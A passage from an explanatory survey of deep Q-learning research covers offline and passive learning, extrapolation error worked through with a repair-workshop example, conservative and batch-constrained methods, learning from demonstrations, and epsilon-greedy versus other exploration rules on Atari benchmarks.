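| Asterix | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Bank Heist | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Battle Zone | 1.09 | 0.13 | 2.16 |

The improved streaming agent beat DQN on all six of these games. The same extra task didn't reliably help Stream-Q. It lowered its score on Assault from 1.48 to 0.97 but raised it on Battle Zone from 0.13 to 0.64.

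*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a different update rule in Stream-Q's Atari setup, notes that the DQN scores in the reference plots came from an earlier publication. The streaming agents use a different network from DQN's, with layer normalisation, so a difference in score can't be attributed to streaming alone.

Streaming also remains inefficient for some physical tasks. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), normalisation has made it possible to train some robots from scratch, but walking on four legs and handling objects are still hard to learn this way.

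### Where value-based agents stand on Atari

Agents descended from DQN have improved greatly since 2015. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) lists median scores over 53 games, where 100% is a human tester's score. After 200 million frames, DQN scored 79% and Rainbow scored 231%. A retuned Rainbow scored 206% after only 10 million frames. Implementation also matters. A simplified Rainbow, without Double DQN and two other components, scored 146% after 200 million frames.

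Replay-based agents still scored much higher than PQN in a five-game comparison in *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024). The paper's agent, BTR, adds further improvements to Rainbow. BTR's interquartile mean score was 12.18 times the human level after 200 million frames, compared with 3.86 times for PQN after 400 million. BTR took 22 hours per game and PQN took two, though they ran on different software. Both agents received information about when the player lost a life, which considerably affects scores.

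BTR and PQN differ in many ways besides replay, so the comparison doesn't show that replay memory is responsible for BTR's lead. PQN's simpler design also leaves room for improvement. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), for instance, builds on PQN by replacing the part of the network that processes images. BTR learns more from each frame, but PQN is currently the better choice when a fast simulator can produce frames quickly.

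## Experiments in which the learner does not collect its own data

Because Q-learning is off-policy, DQN should in principle be able to learn from any agent's experience that covers enough states and actions. Ordinary training tests this only weakly, because most of the replay memory comes from the agent's own recent play. A stronger test is to have one agent act and another learn. In such tests, a deep network often fails to learn from data from which the acting agent learned successfully.

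### A passive twin

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained Double DQN agents in pairs on Atari games. The active agent played and learned as usual, while the passive agent played only during evaluation. Both trained on the same minibatches in the same order, with the same network design and loss function. They differed only in their random starting weights and in which of them chose the actions during training.

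The idea came from a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They linked two young animals so that both saw the same scenes, but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

The passive agents generally failed to learn from data that had been sufficient for the active agents that collected it. Ostrovski and colleagues plot learning curves showing this gap for 57 games, with three pairs of agents per game. After 100 million steps, the greedy actions of the two networks in a pair differed in more than 75% of states, on average. Their values tended to be similar for the actions the active agent normally took, but less so for the others. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training. The researchers found the same gap in small control tasks, in simplified Atari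 games and with a more advanced agent.

### Extrapolation error, step by step

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup had found a similar gap with simulated robots three years earlier, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). They attributed it to extrapolation error, which arises when a learning target includes the value of an action that is rare or absent in the data. The network still outputs a value for that action, but it may be very inaccurate.

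The workshop from the first section has two actions, run and repair, so we can follow the error by hand. Suppose the data come from a technician who always runs a good machine and always repairs a worn one. This is the best policy, and its correct values are 40 for the good machine and 30 for the worn one. The data contain no example of running a worn machine. The network has learned that running a good machine is valuable, so it estimates that running a worn one is worth 50, when the optimal value is 27.

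1. Whenever a machine wears out, the maximum in the target selects running it, because 50 is the highest estimate in that state.
2. No logged transition contains that action, so no update compares the 50 with what would actually happen.
3. Bootstrapping spreads the error. The value x of running a good machine now satisfies x = 12 + 0.8 × (½x + ½ × 50), which gives 53.3. Repairing a worn machine rises to −2 + 0.8 × 53.3 = 40.7.

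| State and action | In the log | Learned value | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run | yes | 53.3 | 40 |
| Worn, repair | yes | 40.7 | 30 |
| Worn, run | no | 50 | 27 |

Although the log came from a perfect technician, the greedy policy now never makes repairs. It runs a worn machine forever, which is worth 15 instead of 30. The estimated values of both logged actions already equal their average targets, so more training on the same log would change nothing.

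An agent that collected its own data would soon correct the mistake. It would run a worn machine, receive a reward of 3 and compute a target of 3 + 0.8 × 50 = 43. Each further attempt would lower the estimate until repairing had the higher value.

The example holds the wrong estimate at 50, but in a network that estimate would change along with the others. If the wrong estimate were always 1.5 times the value of running a good machine, the equation would become x = 12 + x, which has no solution, and x would rise by 12 with every round of fitting.

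Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning with a table of values, when trained on fixed data, exactly solves a different problem. In that problem, taking an unlogged action ends the task and gives a reward equal to that action's initial estimated value. In the workshop example, this is as if the owner could sell a worn machine for 50. Even for logged actions, the outcome frequencies in a small dataset can differ from the true ones.

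They tested a deep agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent was DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions, in which a second network proposes the action because there are too many to compare. They used three kinds of data:

- all transitions from a training run of a million steps with a lot of random noise in the actions
- the replay memory of another agent that was training at the same time
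- a million transitions from a trained expert

In all three tests, the learner did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates became unstable or diverged. Training on expert data didn't prevent this, because the data contained no evidence about the non-expert actions that the learner soon preferred.

### Why the passive twin fails

Extrapolation error can arise without bootstrapping, so Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much bootstrapping matters in several variations of their experiment. In one, the active agent's networks computed the targets for both agents. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but the performance gap between them narrowed only slightly. Bootstrapping therefore makes the errors larger but isn't their main cause.

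A further test removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained an agent normally, copied it and froze the original. The original kept playing to produce data, and only the copy continued to train. The copy began as a strong player and trained on data from its own initial policy, yet its play quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The collapse also occurred when the researchers replaced Q-learning with Sarsa, and even with ordinary regression on the observed returns. Regression uses neither bootstrapping nor a maximum, and the data came from the policy being evaluated, so two parts of the deadly triad, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, were missing. The regression error on the data fell as expected, but the estimates for rare actions became inaccurate, and a single overestimate can change the greedy action. An agent with 18 actions and ε = 0.01 takes any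 particular non-greedy action only about once in 1,800 steps, so the data contain few examples to keep those estimates accurate.

The effects of changing the data were consistent with this explanation. When the active agent explored more, the passive agent's score rose relative to the active agent's. Sticky actions made no substantial difference, since they don't add new choices to the data. A larger memory for the passive agent mostly delayed its decline. Extra updates on the same data made it play worse, which rules out too little training as the cause.

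The passive agent's performance also depends on its network. The agent played as well as its active twin when it shared four of its five layers with the twin and trained only the last. The gap between them shrank greatly when the passive network was trained to match all of the active network's outputs, including those for actions not taken. The effect of network size is unclear because the paper's main text links wider networks to a smaller gap and deeper ones to a larger gap, while its appendix describes the opposite.

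The passive agent did much better when 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and it matched the active agent when half did. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data. Their evidence is strongest for data from one policy or a short period of training, and more varied data have given much better results.

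### Learning from DQN's whole training history

In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games, for 200 million frames per agent, and saved everything the agents experienced. This produced five datasets per game, each containing 50 million transitions, with play that ranged from random to skilled. They then trained new agents using only these datasets.

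With as many gradient updates as the original agents, offline DQN did worse than fully trained online DQN on all but a few games. The researchers then allowed five times as many updates. In the table, 100% is the score of fully trained online DQN and 0% is random play:

| Offline agent | Median score | Games on which it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with its original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
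| DQN with Adam | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

Adam is a newer rule for setting each weight's step size. QR-DQN learns a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. REM, introduced in this work, keeps many estimates of each action value. Every update mixes these estimates in random proportions and trains the mixture towards targets mixed in the same proportions.

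These results show that off-policy learning can work on a large scale without any correction for the difference between policies, although DQN in its original form fell short. The scores are also somewhat optimistic. Performance began to fall after too many updates, so the researchers tested the agents in the games and reported their best results. A learner with no access to the environment couldn't choose when to stop this way.

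### Reconciling the results

A few months later, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran a similar Atari test with much less varied data. They trained one DQN for 10 million steps, froze it and had it collect 10 million new transitions, with ε = 0.2 in 80% of episodes and 0.001 in the rest. DQN, QR-DQN and REM all did poorly on nine games when trained on these data. QR-DQN was the best of the three but generally scored below even the noisy policy that had collected the data.

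The main results fit together when we compare the data and the learning algorithms:

| Data | Learner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest million transitions of a training twin | Double DQN | Far below the twin on most games |
| 10 million transitions from one frozen DQN | DQN, QR-DQN, REM | Generally below the policy that collected the data |
| 5 million transitions sampled from a full DQN training run | QR-DQN, REM | About level with online DQN on most of five games |
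| 500,000 transitions sampled from a full run | QR-DQN, REM | Much worse |
| 50 million transitions from a full run | QR-DQN, REM | Better than online DQN on most games |

The second and third rows suggest that the diversity of the data can matter more than its size. Five million transitions from many policies were enough for QR-DQN and REM, while twice as many from one policy were not. The two studies used different training lengths and scoring methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Agarwal and colleagues also trained QR-DQN and REM on data from only the first 20 million frames, which include no expert play but come from many different policies. On most games, both algorithms beat the best policy in those data.

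Dataset size still matters, as the fourth row shows. A random 1% sample of a training run is diverse but contains too few examples of any one situation.

The choice of algorithm can also reverse a result. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the first robot test, in which the data come from a full DDPG training run of a million steps. Offline DDPG again did poorly, but TD3, a successor that reduces overestimation by taking the lower of two value estimates, did much better than the agent that had collected the data. A better algorithm can't fully make up for poor coverage in the data. Switching the optimizer to Adam greatly helped offline DQN on the full training history but had little effect on the gap between Ostrovski and colleagues' twins.

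### Limiting the maximum to familiar actions

One remedy is to exclude unfamiliar actions from the maximum. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup called their version batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). In the workshop example, it would exclude the estimate of 50 for running a worn machine because the technician never did that, and the remaining values would settle at the correct 40 and 30. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in deterministic environments with Q-values stored in a table, the method finds the best policy that uses only state-action pairs in the data.

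The Atari version of BCQ trains a second network to predict which action the data collector would take, and considers only actions that this network rates at least 30% as likely as the most likely one. BCQ outperformed all the other offline methods on all nine games in the 2019 benchmark, but on most of them it only matched the frozen DQN playing without its exploration noise.

The benchmark's settings help explain this. With 18 actions and that mixture of exploration rates, each non-greedy action is about 1% as likely as the greedy one. An accurate prediction network would therefore exclude every action except the frozen DQN's greedy action, leaving the learner little to do but imitate that DQN.

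### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep all actions in the maximum but lower the values of those the data don't support. For each logged state and action, their usual loss is:

```
α [ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged) ] + ½ ( y − Q(s, a_logged) )²
```

The second part is the ordinary Q-learning error. The logarithm in the first part is a smooth approximation of the highest action value in the state, so the first part is large when another action has a higher estimate than the logged one. Here α is the strength of the penalty, not a step size.

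In the technician's log, the penalty keeps lowering the estimate of 50 for running a worn machine, and nothing raises it again. Once that estimate is well below the one for repairing, the penalty on the logged actions shrinks, and their estimates approach 40 and 30.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy is no higher than its true value. The α this requires shrinks as the data grow. They also tested the method on small random samples of the DQN replay data. The other columns give the better score of QR-DQN and REM:

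| Game | Others, 1% of data | Conservative, 1% | Others, 10% | Conservative, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −6.9 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
| Breakout | 11 | 61 | 151 | 269 |
| Q*bert | 384 | 14,012 | 8,624 | 13,856 |
| Seaquest | 673 | 779 | 3,937 | 3,674 |
| Asterix | 387 | 592 | 189 | 156 |

The conservative agent's advantage was largest with 1% of the data, where extrapolation has the most influence. With 10%, the agent was slightly behind on two games.

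The penalty can also preserve bad habits. If b(a) is an action's share of the log in some state and p(a) is its softmax probability under the current estimates, setting the gradient to zero gives:

```
Q(s, a) = target − α [ p(a) / b(a) − 1 ]
```

Suppose a less careful technician always runs a good machine but repairs a worn one on only 5% of days. With α = 1, the estimates for a worn machine settle at about 16.8 for running and 16.3 for repairing, so the agent keeps running it. The target for repairing is 22.9, but the penalty subtracts 6.7 because repairs are rare in the log. Ordinary tabular Q-learning would find the right policy from the same log, because the log contains every action that matters.

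*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data in two simulated locomotion tasks and found that conservative Q-learning did worse as the random share increased. Random actions improve coverage, but they also move the average behaviour in the data further from the best policy, which strengthens the penalty on that policy.

### Learning from demonstrations

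Off-policy learning also lets an agent combine someone else's experience with its own. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Hester, Vecerik and colleagues had a person play 42 Atari games three to twelve times each, which produced 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. Their agent, DQfD, trained on these demonstrations before it began to play, and kept them permanently in its replay memory alongside its own transitions.

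Q-learning alone would have been a poor way to use the demonstrations, for the reason the workshop example shows. The player tried few of the possible actions, so the maximum would often select an action with no data behind it. Hester and colleagues therefore added a loss that raises the demonstrated action above the others:

```
max_a [ Q(s, a) + margin(a) ] − Q(s, a_demonstrated)
```

The margin is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for every other action. If the demonstrated action has a value of 3 and the highest value among the others is 3.5, the loss is 3.5 + 0.8 − 3 = 1.3. The loss is zero only when the demonstrated action's value exceeds all the others by at least 0.8. The agent applies this loss only to the demonstrations, so it can still learn from its own play to prefer other actions.

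Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a similar agent without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games, and that agent needed an average of 83 million steps to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best demonstration on 14 games, whereas pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator on every game. Demonstrations were especially useful in games where rewards are hard to find. On Private Eye, one of these games, DQfD scored about 40,900, compared with a previous best of 15,800.

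On the two games used to compare methods, simply filling the replay memory with demonstrations worked much less well. The off-policy update lets the learner use a person's data, but much of the benefit comes from the extra loss.

DQfD can also work without the game's score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the replay memory holds transitions without rewards, and a separately trained model computes the rewards. Since Q-learning can reuse old transitions, the agent can learn from them again with new rewards after the reward model improves.

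### Long tasks and a billion transitions

Even with better coverage, another problem remains, and it grows with the length of the task. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline agents on up to a billion transitions per environment, a thousand times the usual amount. The four tasks required simulated robots to move many cubes, solve button puzzles or walk through a giant maze. They gave the agents exact positions instead of images to focus on long sequences of decisions. They also checked that the same data-collection method was good enough for easier versions of the tasks.

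None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the eight-cube task. Performance often stopped improving well before the data ran out. Networks up to 35 times larger, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

Park and colleagues studied the cause with DQN in a simpler task, a combination lock. The agent moves through a long row of states and must choose the correct one of two actions in each. Any mistake sends it back to the start, and it receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end. They compared one-step targets with 64-step targets on locks with 256 to 4,096 states, using data that covered the task evenly.

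As the lock got longer, one-step DQN deteriorated faster than the version with longer targets. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step values were much further from the correct ones, and the error grew with distance from the goal. With 512 states, information from the goal passes through about 512 one-step targets but only 8 of the longer ones. If every target added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total would be about 51 for the one-step targets and 0.8 for the longer ones. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates gave little or no improvement.

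Longer targets also helped on many of the robot tasks when nothing else was changed. SHARSA, the method that scaled best, also chooses intermediate goals. One model generates subgoals that resemble those in the data, a value function selects the best, and another model imitates the actions that lead there. SHARSA learns its values with a form of Sarsa, so those values reflect the data collector's behaviour. Only SHARSA and a close variant made meaningful progress on all four tasks, and neither fully mastered them.

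These results are strong evidence that one-step Q-learning scales poorly to long tasks, at least with current networks, but weaker evidence against off-policy learning in general. Park and colleagues note that there are theoretical reasons to think the problem is solvable, and that they can't rule out better settings for one-step DQN. Their remedies also have a drawback, because long targets rely on short stretches of the logged behaviour being close to optimal. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) continues work on this problem by proposing n-step inequalities to learn accurate values.

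### Phone-control agents

Learning from logs is useful for language-model agents because each attempt at a task on a live website or phone takes time and may have real effects. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used only past interactions to train an action-value function for controlling Android phones. At each step the agent gets a screenshot and outputs a command, such as a tap at certain coordinates or text to type. The reward is 1 if another AI model judges that the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

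Training all of a large model with Q-learning targets can be unstable. Bai and colleagues instead started with a model that processes both images and text, and first trained it to recognise how actions change the screen. They then froze it and trained only a small network on top to estimate action values. They say that without the first stage, the value function could ignore the action or diverge by amplifying errors for actions outside the data, which is another case of extrapolation error.

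Digi-Q samples several commands from the current policy, ranks them by estimated value and trains the policy to imitate the best one, instead of searching for the maximum over every possible command. Many commands can therefore contribute to learning from one logged screen, even though the log shows the result of only one. On a benchmark of everyday phone tasks, Digi-Q improved on the best earlier offline method by a relative 21.2%, and in some cases it matched methods trained through interaction with the phone.

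## How well epsilon-greedy explores, compared with other rules

When DQN collects its own data, it uses the exploration rule only to choose actions. The target, r + γ max Q, doesn't contain ε, so a designer can replace epsilon-greedy with any rule that still tries every relevant action, and the agent will still learn about a greedy policy. The choice of rule does affect which rewards the agent finds and how soon.

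### Where single random steps fail

Suppose an agent must make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions. Any mistake ends the episode, and only the 20th correct choice earns a reward. An agent that picks at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. Until its first success, every reward is zero, so the data give the agent no reason to prefer one action to the other.

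Epsilon-greedy can be far worse than random play in this task. With ε = 0.1, which gives the greedy action a probability of 0.95, the chance of success depends on how many greedy actions are already correct:

| States where the greedy action is correct | Chance of reward per episode |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 1 in 10²⁶ |
| 10 of 20 | 1 in 17 trillion |
| 16 of 20 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 17 of 20 | 1 in 19,000 |
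| 20 of 20 | 36% |

Epsilon-greedy outperforms random play only when the greedy policy is right in at least 16 states. It is good at fixing a nearly correct policy but bad at finding a first reward. If ε falls on a fixed schedule, as in DQN, an agent that hasn't found the reward by the end of the schedule will probably never find it.

Random steps in a large space also tend to cancel out. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) measured how long an agent took to reach each square of an open grid when its greedy policy was to walk straight down. With ε at 0.5 or less, the agent rarely left a narrow band around that path.

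The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge resembles the chain of 20 choices. To get the first reward, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb up to a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

The problem can also appear in games where points are easy to get. In Seaquest, a submarine must surface for air and then dive again. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) reports that epsilon-greedy agents never performed this sequence while exploring, although the usual ε of 0.05 still gave good scores.

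### When random exploration is enough

DQN nevertheless learns many Atari games well. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, explain when to expect this, using a quantity they call the myopic exploration gap. It measures how easily an agent can discover that its greedy policy isn't the best one. When the values are in a table, it is:

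```
α = largest possible value of (V_other − V_greedy) / √c
```

V_greedy is the expected return of the greedy policy, and V_other is that of any other policy. The number c measures how rarely the agent gets the data to compare the two. While exploring, the agent must visit each state-action pair at least 1/c times as often as either policy would. The other policy needn't be optimal, because a small improvement that is easy to find is enough for the agent to keep learning.

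Dann and colleagues proved that the number of episodes an agent spends with a bad greedy policy grows at most in proportion to 1/α², apart from factors for the length and complexity of the task. They also constructed tasks in which epsilon-greedy can't do better.

They illustrate the result with three versions of a grid in which the shortest path to the goal takes 13 steps. With four actions and ε = 0.1, each non-greedy action has a probability of 1/40, which gives these figures:

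| Rewards | 1/α² |
|---|---|
| Only at the goal | 2.7 × 10²¹ |
| Also small rewards every three steps along the path | at most 43 million |
| Small rewards that lead to the wrong corner | 2.7 × 10²¹ once the agent has learned the wrong trail |

Frequent rewards therefore help epsilon-greedy only if they lead towards the goal.

In theory, if an agent with a well-chosen ε needs up to h exploratory actions in a row to find an improvement, its total lost reward over T episodes grows roughly as T^((h+1)/(h+2)). This is T^(2/3) for h = 1 and T^(14/15) for h = 13, which is almost as bad as never improving.

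In the simplest case, actions don't affect later states, so a single exploratory action is enough. Rawson and Balan (2022) proved in *Convergence Guarantees for Deep Epsilon Greedy Policy Learning* that an agent with a neural network converges to the best choices in this case. Their error bound shrinks fastest when ε falls as 1/t^(1/3), where t is the time step.

Dann and colleagues assume a constant ε and an agent that refits its values to all past data after each episode. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) argue that the resulting bounds are impractical and often too loose to be useful. They wanted a measure that predicts which tasks standard agents can solve.

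### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues collected 155 deterministic tasks from Atari and two other benchmarks, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. They computed every state and transition, so they knew the optimal policy for each task. DQN found an optimal policy within five million steps in 117 of the tasks.

In 104 of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by learning the action values of completely random play and then always taking the action with the highest value. Random play therefore often shows which action is best, even though it scores badly. PPO, the on-policy method from the PQN comparison, solved 80 of these 104 tasks but only 15 of the other 51.

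The effective horizon extends this idea to tasks where the agent must also look a few steps ahead. It comes from an algorithm that builds a policy one time step at a time:

1. From the current state, try every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play randomly to the end of the episode, and repeat this m times.
3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, then move to the next time step.

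With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T² × A^k × m steps in total. The effective horizon H combines k and m into one exponent:

```
total steps = T² × A^H,   where H = k + log_A(m)
```

H is calculated with the values of k and m that make it smallest while giving the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

In the chain of 20 choices, H is about 20 because random play almost never reaches the reward. Suppose instead that the agent receives a reward at the end of each episode equal to the number of correct choices it made before its first mistake. A correct first choice then gives at least 1 and a wrong one gives 0, so one random episode per action is enough to tell them apart. The same is true at every later step. The algorithm needs only 20 × 2 = 40 episodes, and H is 1. A long delay before the reward is not a problem as long as the agent can tell from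 random play which early choices are better.

Across the 155 tasks, the effective horizon ranked tasks by difficulty for DQN better than earlier measures did. Its rank correlation with the number of steps DQN needed was 0.74, compared with 0.58 for the best earlier measure. The effective horizon was hardly better at predicting whether DQN would solve a task at all, with an accuracy of 86% against 85% for two earlier measures.

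The bounds are still loose. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, H is at most 10.2, so the formula gives about 180 million steps. DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million. The worst-case bound for a task of this size is about 10²⁵ steps.

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policy. The two theories differ on its effect, and neither explains well why it helps DQN. The standard form of shaping leaves Dann and colleagues' gap unchanged, and they attribute shaping's practical benefits to the agent's initial value estimates. Shaping does change the effective horizon, but predictions based on the horizon of how much shaping would help DQN had a correlation of only 0.35 with the measured effects, compared with 0.70 for an earlier measure.

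The effective horizon also does not account for generalization between similar states, which is the main reason to use a neural network. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the work to tasks with random outcomes.

### Rules that keep the original reward

Several alternatives change the agent's behaviour but leave the reward in its targets alone. The simplest is to run many copies of the agent and give each a different ε. David Horgan and colleagues did this in 2018 with Ape-X, a version of DQN in which hundreds of actors play in parallel and send their transitions to one learner. With N actors numbered from 0, actor i uses:

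```
ε_i = 0.4^(1 + 7i/(N − 1))
```

Ape-X's actors use ε values from 0.4 down to about 0.0007. The least exploratory actor has about an even chance of making 1,000 decisions without a random pick, so it can reach states far along the learned path. The most exploratory actor has a 0.6% chance of making ten decisions without one, so it tries many variations near the start. Their experience can go into one memory because Q-learning is off-policy. Ape-X's high scores don't show how much the range of ε values contributed, since the agent also had far more data than DQN and used prioritised replay.

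Dabney and colleagues instead change how long a random action lasts. In their method, εz-greedy, the agent with probability ε picks a random action and repeats it for n steps, where n is drawn with probability proportional to 1/n². About 61% of these runs last one step, but about 3% last 20 steps or more.

Under the new rule, with four actions and ε = 0.1, an agent that isn't already repeating an action starts a run of at least 20 steps in a given direction about once in 1,300 decisions. Under ordinary epsilon-greedy, the chance of 20 exploratory steps in a row in that direction is below one in 10³². The new rule assumes that repeating an action is useful. Dabney and colleagues expect it to do worse than epsilon-greedy when an action has a different effect in each state, or when obstacles often end the episode.

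Bootstrapped DQN, which Ian Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, explores by switching between several output heads of the network, each with its own estimate of every action value. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and acts greedily on its values until the episode ends. If that head overestimates a distant, unfamiliar state, bootstrapping passes the high value back to the actions that lead there. The agent can then follow a consistent route to the state, and the data it collects correct the estimate.

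Noisy networks, from Meire Fortunato and colleagues in 2017, put the randomness in the weights:

```
weight = μ + σ × random noise
```

Training adjusts both μ and σ. The agent takes the action with the highest value under the current noisy weights. Exploration can therefore differ between states, and it fades where the network learns to reduce the effect of the noise. With epsilon-greedy, the chance of a random action is the same in every state.

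### Rules that add a bonus to the reward

A bonus-based agent receives extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

```
y = r + bonus + γ max_a' Q(s', a'; θ⁻)
```

The agent still learns a greedy policy, but for the sum of the original reward and the bonus. In the workshop, running a worn machine has an optimal value of 27 and repairing it has one of 30. An agent that nearly always repairs will rarely have tried running. A one-off bonus of 4 would raise the value of running to 31 and temporarily make it the greedy choice. If the bonus doesn't fade, the final greedy policy may be wrong for the original task.

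*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides these methods by how they produce the bonus. Some use optimistic initial values, some count visits, and others measure how badly a model predicts what happens next. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) uses prediction error. In the submarine problem, its model predicted surfacing poorly, so surfacing earned a large bonus and the agent eventually learned to do it at the right time. A DQN with this bonus learned faster than an epsilon-greedy one on 14 games, which the researchers chose because earlier methods struggled with them.

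Counting visits directly doesn't work with images, because an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a pseudo-count, calculated from a model that estimates how likely each screen is. If p is the model's probability for a screen before it trains on that screen and p' is the probability afterwards, the pseudo-count is:

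```
N = p (1 − p') / (p' − p)
```

For a model that records frequencies, this gives the ordinary count. If a screen has appeared 3 times in 100, then p = 3/100 and p' = 4/101, so N = 3. A model that generalizes also gives a high pseudo-count to a new screen that closely resembles familiar ones. The bonus is roughly proportional to 1/√N, so it shrinks as the agent returns to similar screens.

With this bonus, Double DQN made rapid progress on several hard games, especially Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. The researchers also mixed observed returns into the learning target, which improved results with or without the bonus. The agent's final scores therefore reflect both better exploration and the changed target.

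### Do the alternatives help outside the hard games?

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested several exploration bonuses on the same learner, Rainbow. The newer bonuses didn't significantly improve scores on Montezuma's Revenge or on the full set of seven hard-exploration games. On games where exploration isn't a problem, bonuses sometimes did worse than epsilon-greedy.

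*On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (the 2020 conference version) suggests that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may owe more to changes in architecture than to better exploration. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons that change both the exploration rule and the learner.

Dabney and colleagues compared exploration rules within two agents on 57 Atari games. One was Rainbow, which normally explores with noisy networks. The other was R2D2, a successor to Ape-X with a memory of earlier screens. A median score of 1 is human level. The human gap measures how far an agent falls short of human scores on average, so lower is better:

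| Agent and exploration rule | Median score | Human gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2.03 | 0.139 |
| Rainbow with epsilon-greedy | 2.26 | 0.143 |
| Rainbow with pseudo-count bonus | 1.73 | 0.150 |
| Rainbow with εz-greedy | 2.30 | 0.130 |
| R2D2 | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| R2D2 with prediction-error bonus | 11.14 | 0.151 |
| R2D2 with bootstrapped heads | 16.62 | 0.096 |
| R2D2 with εz-greedy | 17.77 | 0.077 |

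The Rainbow agents trained for 200 million frames and the R2D2 agents for 30 billion, so only rows for the same agent are comparable.

Both bonuses lowered the median score and widened the human gap. They often beat εz-greedy on the hard-exploration games but lost more on the others. Bootstrapped heads made little difference to R2D2. The longer random actions of εz-greedy gave the best median and the smallest human gap with both agents, although they raised Rainbow's median by only 0.04 over epsilon-greedy. The case for εz-greedy is stronger with R2D2, where it reduced the human gap by a quarter.

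### Agent57

An agent doesn't have to use the same amount of exploration in every game. Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. It learns a family of policies, each with its own discount factor and its own weight on a novelty bonus:

```
reward for policy j = r + β_j × novelty bonus
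```

One policy has β = 0 and is trained only on the game's reward. The technical paper, *Agent57*, describes the others as ranging from slightly to very exploratory. Off-policy learning lets the policies share experience, so the purely exploitative policy can learn from a reward that a novelty-seeking policy found. This reduces the main drawback of bonuses, because the agent can explore for novelty without having to seek it when playing for a high score.

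In Agent57, a controller decides which policy each actor follows. It treats the policies like slot machines with unknown and changing payouts, and more often chooses those that have recently scored well. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) note in *Learnable Behavior Control* that Agent57's predecessor, NGU, chose each of its policies with equal probability, however little that policy helped. Both agents needed tens of billions of frames.

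MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), greatly reduced the number of frames needed. After 200 million frames, it scored about 862,000 on Asterix, more than Agent57's 763,000 after 90 billion. But on Alien it scored 41,000, far below Agent57's 253,000.

Fan and colleagues mixed several learned policies into one behaviour and had a controller choose the mixture. Their agent beat the human world record on 24 games within a billion frames. It learns policies directly alongside values, so it isn't strictly a descendant of DQN, but like DQN it relies on learning from another policy's data.

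Newer value-based agents such as PQN and Stream-Q still use epsilon-greedy, and researchers built on both in 2025 and 2026. These agents are mainly designed to make training faster or less resource-intensive, and PQN remains weak on tasks that are hard to explore.

### Policy churn

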